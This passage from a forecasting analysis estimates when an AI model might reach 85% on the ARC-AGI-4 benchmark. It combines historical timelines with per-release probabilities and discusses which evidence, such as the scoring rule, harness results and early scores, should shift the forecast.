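### Step 4: Adjust for what is different this time

ARC Prize will select tasks that current models fail, as it did for ARC-AGI-2 and 3. The launch-to-85% times and the estimate of p already include the effect of this selection, so lowering the forecast to account for it would count it twice.

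Open-ended scoring would be new to ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and software can check their answers exactly. All three earlier versions allow such checks, which makes it practical to train on large numbers of generated tasks. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for new ideas that people have to judge, this kind of training becomes slower and more expensive.

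How much slower depends on the design, which ARC Prize hasn't published. The job advert makes it fairly plausible that players will be able to win a game only by inventing a new tool or strategy, but software could still check whether they had won. ARC Prize also needs to score dozens of models cheaply and consistently, and developers could approximate whatever method it chooses. Halving p from 1/3 to 1/6 is a guess at the size of the effect.

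Faster AI research, by contrast, raises the chance. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If that held across the industry and doubled the number of useful advances in a year, it would almost exactly cancel the halving of p. The chance would be 92% with 32 attempts at p = 1/6, compared with 94% with 16 attempts at p = 1/3. But a full doubling is probably too generous, because the 2026 scores already reflect some of the speed-up.

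If the adjustments roughly cancel, p stays at 1/3, but if open-ended scoring matters more, p is 1/6. The rest of the forecast uses both cases.

### Step 5: Combine the estimates

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average their probabilities. Weighting them equally is a judgement call, but there's little basis for a more refined weighting.

| Estimate | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
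|---|---|---|---|
| Times of the earlier versions | 21% | 41% | 63% |
| Release count, p = 1/3 | 53% | 94% | over 99% |
| Release count, p = 1/6 | 13% | 51% | 92% |
| Average | 29% | 62% | 85% |

In this illustrative forecast, the chance that a model scores 85% on ARC-AGI-4 is therefore about 30% within 6 months of launch, 60% within 12 months and 85% within 24 months. If the benchmark launches in late March 2027, a model is somewhat more likely than not to reach that score by late March 2028. The six-month figure may be a little high, because none of the four releases made while the ARC-AGI-3 record was below 5% gained 10 points.

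The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | 12-month forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| p = 1/3 in both release counts | 76% |
| p = 1/6 in both | 48% |
| p = 1/12 in both | 23% |
| Four large gains needed instead of three | 50% |
| Seven releases a quarter instead of four | 76% |
| Earlier versions timed from the 2024 prize | 76% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the chance of a large gain per release, which depends mainly on how ARC Prize scores invention. Dating the earlier versions more strictly, by applying the cost limit to ARC-AGI-1 and requiring a verified score on ARC-AGI-2, raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 18 months but lowers the 12-month forecast by only about one percentage point.

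### What should change the forecast

The scoring rule should change the forecast more than any other evidence, and it will be public on launch day, before the scores show any trend. If software can check success on every task, p = 1/3 is the better assumption and the 12-month forecast rises to about 76%. If the score depends on human judgement of how original an answer is, a forecast of 48% or less is more sensible.

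First scores deserve much less weight than they'll get. When OpenAI announced o3, Willison quoted an early estimate that the model might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The best models started far lower and still reached 85% in 13 months. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's paper lists Opus 4.6 first at launch with 0.50%, while The Decoder gave it 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A ranking that unstable is almost useless for predicting who will lead later. A gain well above such noise, like Opus 4.8's 1.5% in June, is more informative.

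After launch, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update p with each release, giving more weight to values that made the observed results more likely. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal confidence in p = 1/3 and p = 1/6, and exactly two of the first four releases make large gains. That outcome has a 30% chance if p = 1/3 and a 12% chance if p = 1/6, so confidence in 1/3 rises from 50% to 72%. If none of the four makes a large gain, confidence in 1/3 falls from 50% to 29%. This second update should be smaller while the record score is still below 5%, because ARC-AGI-3 also had no large gains at that stage.

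If a model scores much higher with one harness than with another, that is a reason to expect scores to rise faster, because the model already has abilities that don't show up in its lower score. ARC Prize expects the most general ideas from outside harnesses to be built into models, as happened when chain-of-thought prompting, originally an outside technique, led to o1. If a model scores near zero with every harness, it probably lacks the ability to invent, and the forecast should move to a later date.

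Partial successes are worth tracking only if they come from the kind of system being forecast. In a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in summer 2025, the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which moves change the screen. It mostly explored until it found a winning combination. That score would have been a misleading guide to frontier models, which scored below 1% on the full benchmark seven months later. A frontier model completing even one whole ARC-AGI-4 task, with an explanation of how it did so, would be much better evidence.

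Results on similar private tests affect how to interpret an 85% score more than they affect the forecast date. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, one such test, than on ARC-AGI-3. If models also improve far less on similar tests than on ARC-AGI-4, developers have probably found a way to train for ARC-AGI-4's format. That would raise the chance of an 85% score but make the score weaker evidence that models can invent.
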